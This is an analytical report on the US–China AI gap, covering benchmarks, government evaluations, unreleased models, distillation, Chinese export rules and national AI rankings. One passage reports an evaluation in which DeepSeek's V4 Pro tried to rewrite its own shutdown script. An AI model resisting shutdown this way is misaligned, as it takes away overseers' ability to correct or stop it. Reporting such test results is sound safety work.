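Saturation also shortens the measured gap. When the best models all score between 96% and 100% on a mathematics test, the test can't show how much better one is than another. To avoid this problem, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the years since 2022 into eras and judges each era's models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The first era's benchmarks were mostly simple, such as multiple-choice questions. Today's models would show almost no gap on those benchmarks, and the models of 2023 would all have done equally badly on the hardest current ones.

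Votes and task tests measure different things. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it immediately ranked first in Arena's voting on front-end coding (the visible part of websites), ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That same month, the two government institutes found it well behind American models at hacking. People can see whether a web page looks good, but they can't easily tell whether its code is secure. Kimi K3's other results fell between these two. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to Interconnects' newsletter article *Kimi K3*. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

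Most of these tests also leave out price or report it separately. CAISI compared costs on seven benchmarks, and V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of them. The difference from larger models is much greater. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

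Testers usually give each model the same amount of text to work with, not the same amount of money. Equal spending would probably shorten the gap on tasks where a user can recognise a correct answer, because the cheap model could keep trying. It would help much less on tasks the model can't do at all. V4 Pro still did worse in the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at cyber tasks even when it was new.

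### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI, like BIS, is part of the US Commerce Department. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart for V4 Pro seems to show the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis' index shows it staying roughly constant. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, reported "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title and criticised the models on performance, cost, security and adoption.

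It's unclear which result would suit Washington, though. A large gap suggests that export controls are working, which pleases the officials who enforce them, while a small gap helps people who want stricter controls and more money for American AI.

CAISI has also been fairer to Chinese models than the objection implies. It criticised DeepSeek on cost in 2025, but reported in 2026 that V4 Pro was mostly cheaper than its American equivalent. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Zhipu recommends, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. It also found that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cybersecurity, at the short end of AISI's range for the same model.

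The remaining problem is that outsiders can't run PortBench, one of the three benchmarks behind the eight-month figure. They have to take CAISI's word that the tasks are fair and don't favour American models. This is hard to fix because a private test has to stay private to be useful, though another country's institute could build a similar one.

Estimates that don't rely on CAISI's figures show gaps of a similar length. Epoch found an average gap of seven months up to the end of 2025. In its September 2026 test of how well models understand photos of IKEA furniture being assembled, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The independent analysis of private benchmarks found a gap of eight to ten months.

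## What tests of released models can miss

All these tests compare models that companies chose to release, so the results depend on release decisions as well as ability. If two laboratories finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases its model immediately and the other waits five months, the second will appear five months behind.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

American laboratories hold some models back from release. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but planned to withhold the other model, which was stronger at mathematics, for months. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies normally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months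 before a possible release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. More recently, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

Some models never reach the public. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three that American companies gave only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026: GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos.

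Much less is known about Chinese laboratories. They do have unreleased models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new risk policy sorts such models into tiers. There seems to be no published figure for how long Chinese laboratories hold models before releasing them. Companies that are short of money and customers have good reason to release quickly. But Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese regulation probably lengthens development and deployment, though only for products aimed at the public. A laboratory waiting for approval could still use its model for research.

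Unequal delays shift the gap by simple arithmetic:

real gap = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose the released models are seven months apart. The delays below are invented.

| American delay | Chinese delay | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 0 |

If American and Chinese laboratories hold their models back for the same length of time before release, the delay doesn't change the gap between them. For China to be level, its laboratories would have to hold models back seven months longer than American ones do. That is hard to believe of a company like Moonshot, which has been releasing a major model about every six months. At every launch, it would already have had the next model finished, even as it lost customers to better American models. A difference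 of two or three months in either direction is much more plausible, and three months would be enough to turn a seven-month gap into four or ten.

The arithmetic also assumes that laboratories eventually release the model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people gave a clear answer about what laboratories would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly because releasing the original would let rivals copy it. These are forecasts from a small group, but if they are right, the gap between public models could stay at a few months while the gap between the laboratories' best models grew.

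Outsiders may soon learn a little more about the models American companies use internally. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers all call for reports on the risks of internal use. These reports describe safeguards and remaining risks, which may hint at what a model can do. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

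### A secret state project

The Chinese state could also be running a large AI project without releasing anything from it. The public allegations are vague. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec has said that China operates models that aren't public, but he could have meant ordinary company models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, assuming that China was also racing to build AGI, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get there first. Neither statement is evidence that a secret project exists.

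China can evidently keep an important technical project out of the news for years, however. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China can't buy. Former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML had worked on it, some of them under false names. But that project only had to build one machine in one laboratory, and a frontier AI project needs far more equipment.

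OpenAI's research used about half of its compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese project of that size would have needed almost half of all the AI chips in China at the time. If it used Huawei's chips, its computing equipment alone would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, and the project would fill about 11 campuses like the one at Horinger. It would also need hundreds of experienced engineers, most of whom already work for companies that would notice if they left.

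| What the project needs | Traces it could leave | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Other countries' export records for chips and servers | Huawei chips made and delivered inside China |
| Buildings and power | Construction, cooling units and substations in satellite images | Who is using the chips, and for what |
| Engineers | Job advertisements and departures from known companies | Staff who stay on a company's payroll |
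| Research | Well-known authors who stop publishing | Methods nobody writes up |

A secret project can be revealed when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar drop in publications would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because AI laboratories also stop publishing for commercial reasons and foreigners have lost access to much of the Chinese literature.

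Satellite images are the best check on a very large project, since it is hard to hide the heat from a gigawatt of computing. But an analyst who finds a large campus can't tell whether it houses a secret project or a cloud business. The state could also take over part of a commercially owned data centre with a well-known purpose, which would leave nothing new to photograph.

A smaller project would be much easier to hide. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have needed only about 5% of the chips in China at the end of 2025 and a single campus slightly larger than Horinger. It could do useful work on cyber operations or intelligence, but it would be unlikely to overtake American laboratories with many times its compute unless its researchers had found much better methods and kept them secret.

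Stealing a model would leave even fewer traces. Acharya and Delaney call America's unreleased models its greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would need chips to run it but could skip the training, which takes so many chips and engineers. Counting data centres would not reveal the theft. American companies might detect it in their own records but might not announce it.

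### Is Beijing trying to build AGI in a hurry?

Chan thinks the Chinese government isn't prioritizing building the most capable model. The 2017 plan and AI Plus support his view, since both devote far more attention to uses of AI. But these public plans can't rule out a secret plan to build such a model.

Beijing is also open about wanting strong models. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a "whole-of-nation" approach to developing foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and a huge state programme to build computing infrastructure. The new five-year plan also mentions general AI. But these ambitions don't show that the state is concentrating the country's chips and researchers on one urgent project.

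Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its plans are. If it believed it had a year or two to reach AGI before the United States, it would probably have bought every chip it could get, but it limited purchases of the H200, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers. The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek also looks like ordinary industrial policy.

Supporters of the secret-project theory could argue that the state has reserved chips for itself and left companies short. That would explain the shortages at Tencent and DeepSeek, but so would American export controls, which are known to exist. A secret crash programme still looks unlikely as of late 2026, although Beijing could change its mind, and the alarm in China over Mythos is an obvious reason to. A modest secret effort, especially for cyber operations, is quite plausible.

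### How much did Chinese models learn from American ones?

Tests of released models also don't show where a model's abilities came from, so they can overstate the capability of a developer that relies on distillation.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers also use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

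In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China make the broadest claim, that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Unauthorised distillation was one of several subjects of the inquiry (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The committees name three companies as sources of documents, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three are American, so they know about using Chinese models but probably little about how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who know more about distillation but compete with the companies they accuse.

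DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. The denial covers only R1, which dates from January 2025, and does not extend to Moonshot or MiniMax.

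The accounts are good evidence of large-scale distillation, if Anthropic identified their owners correctly. Measuring how much the Chinese models gained from it is much harder. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, which only the developer could do. The larger gap on private benchmarks might mean that Chinese models have copied answers without learning the underlying skill, but training on questions like the public ones would produce the same pattern.

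Distillation alone doesn't easily explain how well Zhipu's newest model builds complete cyberattacks. At this task it matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model that had been kept from general release and that Zhipu presumably couldn't query at scale. Zhipu may have learned from weaker American models that were commercially available, but it seems to have done a good part of the work itself.

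If access to American models ended tomorrow, Chinese models would keep the abilities they already have, but the next generation would cost more to train. Developers would have to pay experts to write examples, or train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This trial and error uses a lot of compute, so losing distillation would hurt developers most while chips were scarce. They could also learn from one another's open-weight models, but this would mostly spread existing skills within China.

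Blocking Chinese developers' access to American models would probably widen the gap for a while, especially in subjects where a computer can't check the answer. How long this lasted would depend on the compute available and on how much Chinese researchers had learned to do themselves. The House report also blames American firms for supplying data used to train Chinese models, and blocking access to the models wouldn't stop that.

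Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, expects American pressure to have a larger effect. In remarks carried by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai argues that the pressure would end China's pattern of catching up with American closed models, and that Washington fears what would replace that pattern. Cai doesn't speak for the developers, but the argument implies that American models have set the direction so far. A developer forced to choose its own direction might find something better, or might waste much of its scarce compute on ideas that American laboratories have already tried and dropped.

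### If Chinese models stop being downloadable

Most of the good evidence about China's AI capability exists because anyone can download the models. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (1 October 2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

Officials had been discussing limits for months. The Reuters report *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) describes meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, possibly only future ones, and whether to make leaking AI technology a national security offence. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and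 chips*, one idea was to stop foreigners from downloading the parameters but still let them pay to use the models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered system in which the most sensitive models would be either unreleased or available only within China.

The rules China proposed in October were milder. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those China bans or restricts from export (商务部, 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment.

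A ministry spokesman told Xinhua, the state news agency, that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which are granted more or less on application. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and paid services. Days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received the right to release open models and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

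As drafted, the controls would give officials a register of what companies plan to release and a licensing system in which they could end automatic approval, but they would not close China's models. Some of the limits concern the abilities that foreign governments most want to test. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. It would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

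In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing hasn't decided whether to crack down. He points out that people have predicted a crackdown since R1 came out, yet the open releases have continued. In July Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability", and Webster warns against quoting only the call for openness. His view seems to fit the evidence better than a firm prediction either way, although he was writing before the October draft.

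A company may restrict its models before the government does. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its parameters. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy's three tiers. DeepSeek may release a first-tier model, which poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model already available. A second-tier model poses equal or greater risk, and its release has to meet extra conditions. The third tier is presumably for models that match the closed frontier, and DeepSeek can't release their parameters unless it has documented a safety margin.

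Risk tends to rise with ability, so DeepSeek is most likely to hold back or delay the models that would best show outsiders how far China has come. The tiers may still delay few models in practice, and DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights in the same document.

Testing would be much worse without the parameters, even if foreigners could still pay to use the models. With the parameters, a tester can run the same model repeatedly, remove its safeguards to see its full ability, and keep the test questions secret. Testing through a paid service sends the questions to the developer's computers, so CAISI would have to reveal its private PortBench tasks to the company it was testing. The developer could also change the model without telling anyone, or refuse to serve the tester. If Beijing kept a model inside China, foreigners would have to rely on the developer's own scores, which for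 DeepSeek's V4 Pro were much more favorable than CAISI's.

Chinese evaluators could fill part of the gap. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to test a version of V4 Pro, and the results were published on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time with DeepSeek's filters off and 12% with them on. An evaluator that publishes unfavourable results like these deserves some trust, but foreign governments may hesitate to rely on one hired by the developer.

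Chinese researchers already face this problem with American models, most of which have never been downloadable. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it couldn't check its users' nationality. Officials later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Chinese officials who want to judge how dangerous Mythos is have to rely largely on what Anthropic and Western institutes publish.

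Withholding models would also distort the measured gap. If DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped releasing the parameters of their best models in 2027, the open-weight gap would grow every month, even if their internal models were improving as fast as before. Supporters of export controls would need to check whether Chinese developers had fallen behind or had only stopped publishing before taking the wider gap as proof that the controls were working.

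## Measures of leadership beyond the best model

If Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, outsiders will have to judge China more by other evidence, such as its research, its factories and the number of people who use AI. Some organisations combine dozens of such measures into one score per country. Two of the best-known rankings, one American and one Chinese, put the United States first and China second, but they differ on whether the gap is growing.

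### How analysts build a national ranking

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, which include research, the economy, infrastructure and public opinion. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain the method. Nobody can add dollars to patents, so the tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

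rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Four senior members of the Stanford team each chose weights from 0 to 10 for the indicators and groups, and the tool uses the median of their choices. A group's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's total is the weighted average of its groups.

Which country ranks first can depend on the weights given to the indicators. This example uses three indicators on which the two countries differ greatly, and assumes that the lowest country's value is zero.

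| Indicator | United States | China | US rescaled | China rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 100 | 4.3 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 16.3 | 100 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 42.4 | 68.1 |
| Total with weights of 6, 2 and 2 | | | 65.4 | 42.6 |

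China leads by a wide margin when all measures have equal weight, but the United States leads by almost as much if investment counts three times as much as each other measure. The order changes when investment gets about 47% of the total weight. No fact about AI shows whether investment deserves more or less than that, so Stanford sensibly lets users change the weights. *The Emerging Geography of AI*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, weights innovation, capital, rules and data equally, which is also a choice.

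The choice of indicators matters just as much. Stanford's 2024 list had nothing on robots, electricity or the share of businesses using AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered including business use, but the surveys covered too few countries. The list included two measures of degree courses taught in English, five that use LinkedIn data, and two from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, to which Chinese owners have largely stopped submitting results. When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford's tool uses the median of all countries, which would understate China on any measure of size.

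The state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produces the main Chinese ranking with Peking University. It covers 46 countries and uses 41 indicators. 刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* that the United States scored 78.44 points in July and China 60.49. A Chinese state institute has little reason to overstate the American lead, so this is decent evidence that the overall lead isn't only a result of Americans choosing the indicators.

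Stanford's latest AI vibrancy scores are 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. They appear to come from the November 2025 release, which extends the data through 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*).

| Year of data | American lead, Stanford | American lead, Chinese institute |
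|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29.9 points | 22.0 points |
| 2024 | 41.7 points | 20.0 points |
| 2025 | Not yet published | 18.0 points |

Between 2023 and 2024 the lead grew by 12 points in one ranking and shrank by two in the other. Stanford revised its indicators between releases, which may explain part of the difference. Another reason is that Stanford always scores the top country as 100. American private investment grew much faster than Chinese investment in 2025, so China's rescaled value for investment would fall from about 8.5 to 4.3 even though Chinese companies raised a third more money. The individual indicators are more informative than either ranking's total score.

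### Papers, patents and researchers

China leads in the quantity of research. Chinese researchers contributed to 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6% of citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The count covers only papers in English, so it probably understates China's share, and 39% of papers could not be assigned to any country.

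The most-cited papers are more evenly divided. Americans helped write 46 of the top 100 AI papers of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, and researchers in China helped write 41, up from 33. This is good evidence that the quality of Chinese research has improved. But papers have become a worse guide to who has the best models, because companies now publish less of their important work. Industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier.

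Patents show an even larger difference between quantity and influence. China received about six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024, but American patents receive 52% of the citations from later patents, and Chinese patents 30%. Part of the American lead in citations is due to age, since the United States accounted for 42.8% of new AI patents in 2015 and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Comparing patents at the same age avoids this problem, and after ten years about 19% of American AI patents still have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

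Citations are an imperfect measure too, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. Still, American filings often cite Chinese patents, much more than Chinese filings cite American ones, so the Chinese patents are not worthless. A patent also doesn't show that anyone uses the invention, and a laboratory may keep a valuable training method secret instead of patenting it.

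Good comparisons of the two countries' AI researchers are harder to find. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which is second. But Zeki, the company that supplied the data, doesn't cover China, so the count can't be used to compare the two countries. America has traditionally had the advantage of attracting people trained elsewhere, including many of China's best, but that advantage is weakening. The 12-month average net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The data can't show whether the Chinese researchers who might once have moved to America are now working in China.

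### Robots and electricity

China's lead in industrial robots is still growing. Its factories installed 295,000 in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and had just over 2 million in use, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59% of the total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Foreign companies made 45% of the robots installed in China.

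China has the most robots of any country, about 2 million, but fewer per factory worker than South Korea or the United States. The Robot Report, an industry news site, gives China 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, and ranks the United States eighth in the world on this measure, ahead of China. The Chinese figures imply a manufacturing workforce of around 122 million, far larger than that of the United States.

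Neither measure shows how much AI the robots use. Many industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and such a welding arm counts the same as one that can recognise a misplaced part. China's share of humanoid robots, which depend more on AI, is larger still. The Chinese institute puts it at 88.7% of units shipped in 2025. But shipments don't show that the machines do useful work, and Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. China's advantage is mainly in manufacturing, and that advantage would become very valuable if AI made the robots much more capable.

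Electricity is a more immediate advantage for China. The Chinese institute says that data centres account for about 0.72% of China's generating capacity and a higher share of America's, and that China's grid has relatively more room. This is plausible, because the United States has more than twice China's data-centre capacity and produces less energy.

China's spare electricity partly makes up for its worse chips. Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI (1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents). A Chinese company using Huawei chips therefore needs almost twice as much power for the same computing speed, and China is well placed to supply it. But electricity can't replace chips that Huawei can't make, so the surplus will matter most if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

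Counting data centres is a poor way to compare infrastructure because definitions vary, and a small server room and a gigawatt campus may each count as one. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, which implies that China has fewer than 543. SemiAnalysis, however, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities.

### The spread of Chinese models

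According to the Chinese institute, Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in downloads and in derivative models (versions that other developers have adapted). This fits the much larger number of Chinese organisations releasing big open models. Derivatives are slightly better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody has worked on each one. An automated system can download the same model many times, and a person may download a model and never run it.

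However, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together earn less than 2% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices explain part of the difference. The Chinese institute says leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much per token (a short piece of text) as comparable American ones. At American prices, the same use would bring in about four times as much, which is still less than 8% of the American companies' revenue.

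That comparison leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance, and everyone who runs a Chinese model on their own machines without paying its developer. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of those users. There could be enough of them to make Chinese models the most widely used in some countries or industries, but the download figures can't establish that.

It is also unclear how much China gains when foreigners use its models. If an American company runs Qwen on rented American servers, the cloud provider gets the rent and the company gets a cheap model. Alibaba may gain a better reputation and more programmers who know its tools, which could help it sell other services later. The Chinese state gains some influence over the technology other countries rely on, but it can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded.

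### Who uses AI, and what counts as use

The AI Plus plan aims for more than 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the 70% as a share of the population, which would be roughly 980 million people.

If using a chatbot counts, China is already much of the way to the first target. It had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate above 50%, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report described in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The two figures are consistent if the rate is a share of the whole population of about 1.4 billion. On that basis, another 280 million users by the end of 2027 would meet the target. Most of this use is fairly simple, with 76% of users asking AI to answer questions.

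The official figures for industry are harder to reconcile. In Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on 1 December, the state planning agency put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. Both could be true if manufacturing is behind other key industries, or if the planning agency counts an industry once a few of its companies use AI. The ministry's figure is more useful because the official specified what it is a share of.

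Independent evidence doesn't show clearly which country uses AI more. China was ahead in the survey of organisations that CSIS cites, but a manager can truthfully report using AI if one department has tried a chatbot. Microsoft's estimates for working-age people put the United States ahead. Stanford HAI's newer figure for American use is 28.3%, which ranks 24th in the world.

Microsoft's figure for China, 15.4%, is less than a third of the official rate for mid-2026. Eight months of growth might explain part of the difference, and Microsoft probably has little data on the use of Chinese apps. The official count may also include people who have used AI only once or twice. Stanford HAI's report is similarly puzzling, since it puts "population adoption" of generative AI at 53%, almost double its figure for the United States. The definition of a user seems to affect these rates more than the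 country does, so an official Chinese rate shouldn't be compared with an American estimate made in a different way.

### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

Companies' use of existing models gives good support to Kyle Chan's argument that AI's benefits come through wide use. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of organisations use AI, but that the share deploying agents is below 10% in nearly every business function. Most organisations are held back by the need to reorganise work, connect old software and train staff, rather than by the limits of the best available model. A slightly better model does little to help with those tasks.

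Wider use of AI could outweigh better models. Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development. If American companies gained 26% from better models but used them for a tenth of their work, while Chinese companies gained 14% but used AI for a fifth of theirs, the overall gain would be 2.6% in America and 2.8% in China. The shares of work are invented, but the difference in gains probably overstates the American advantage in quality, because a model a few months behind is unlikely to be only about half as useful for such tasks.

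The calculation doesn't work for tasks that a weaker model can't do at all. For example, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in the British and American tests of browser attacks, and giving it to a million more people wouldn't have changed that. Scientific research may be similar, if the most valuable discoveries need abilities that only the best models have. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the country with the best model could improve its models faster than its rival can spread an older one.

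Cheap models are also a weak basis for a national advantage, because other countries can easily use them. American companies can use Qwen and Kimi as well as Claude and ChatGPT, whereas the United States can keep its most capable models away from China, as it did with Mythos. China's factories, robots and power supply are more exclusive advantages.

Wide use of AI probably matters more for economic growth over the next decade, while having the best model matters more in cyber operations and perhaps in research. Even if Chan is right, concluding that China leads would still require evidence that it is ahead in using AI. That evidence is fairly good for the number of factory robots but weak for offices, hospitals and most other workplaces. In Jinan, one of more than 30 national pilot bases for applying AI is still trying to fix industrial software that is hard to use and poorly suited to factories.
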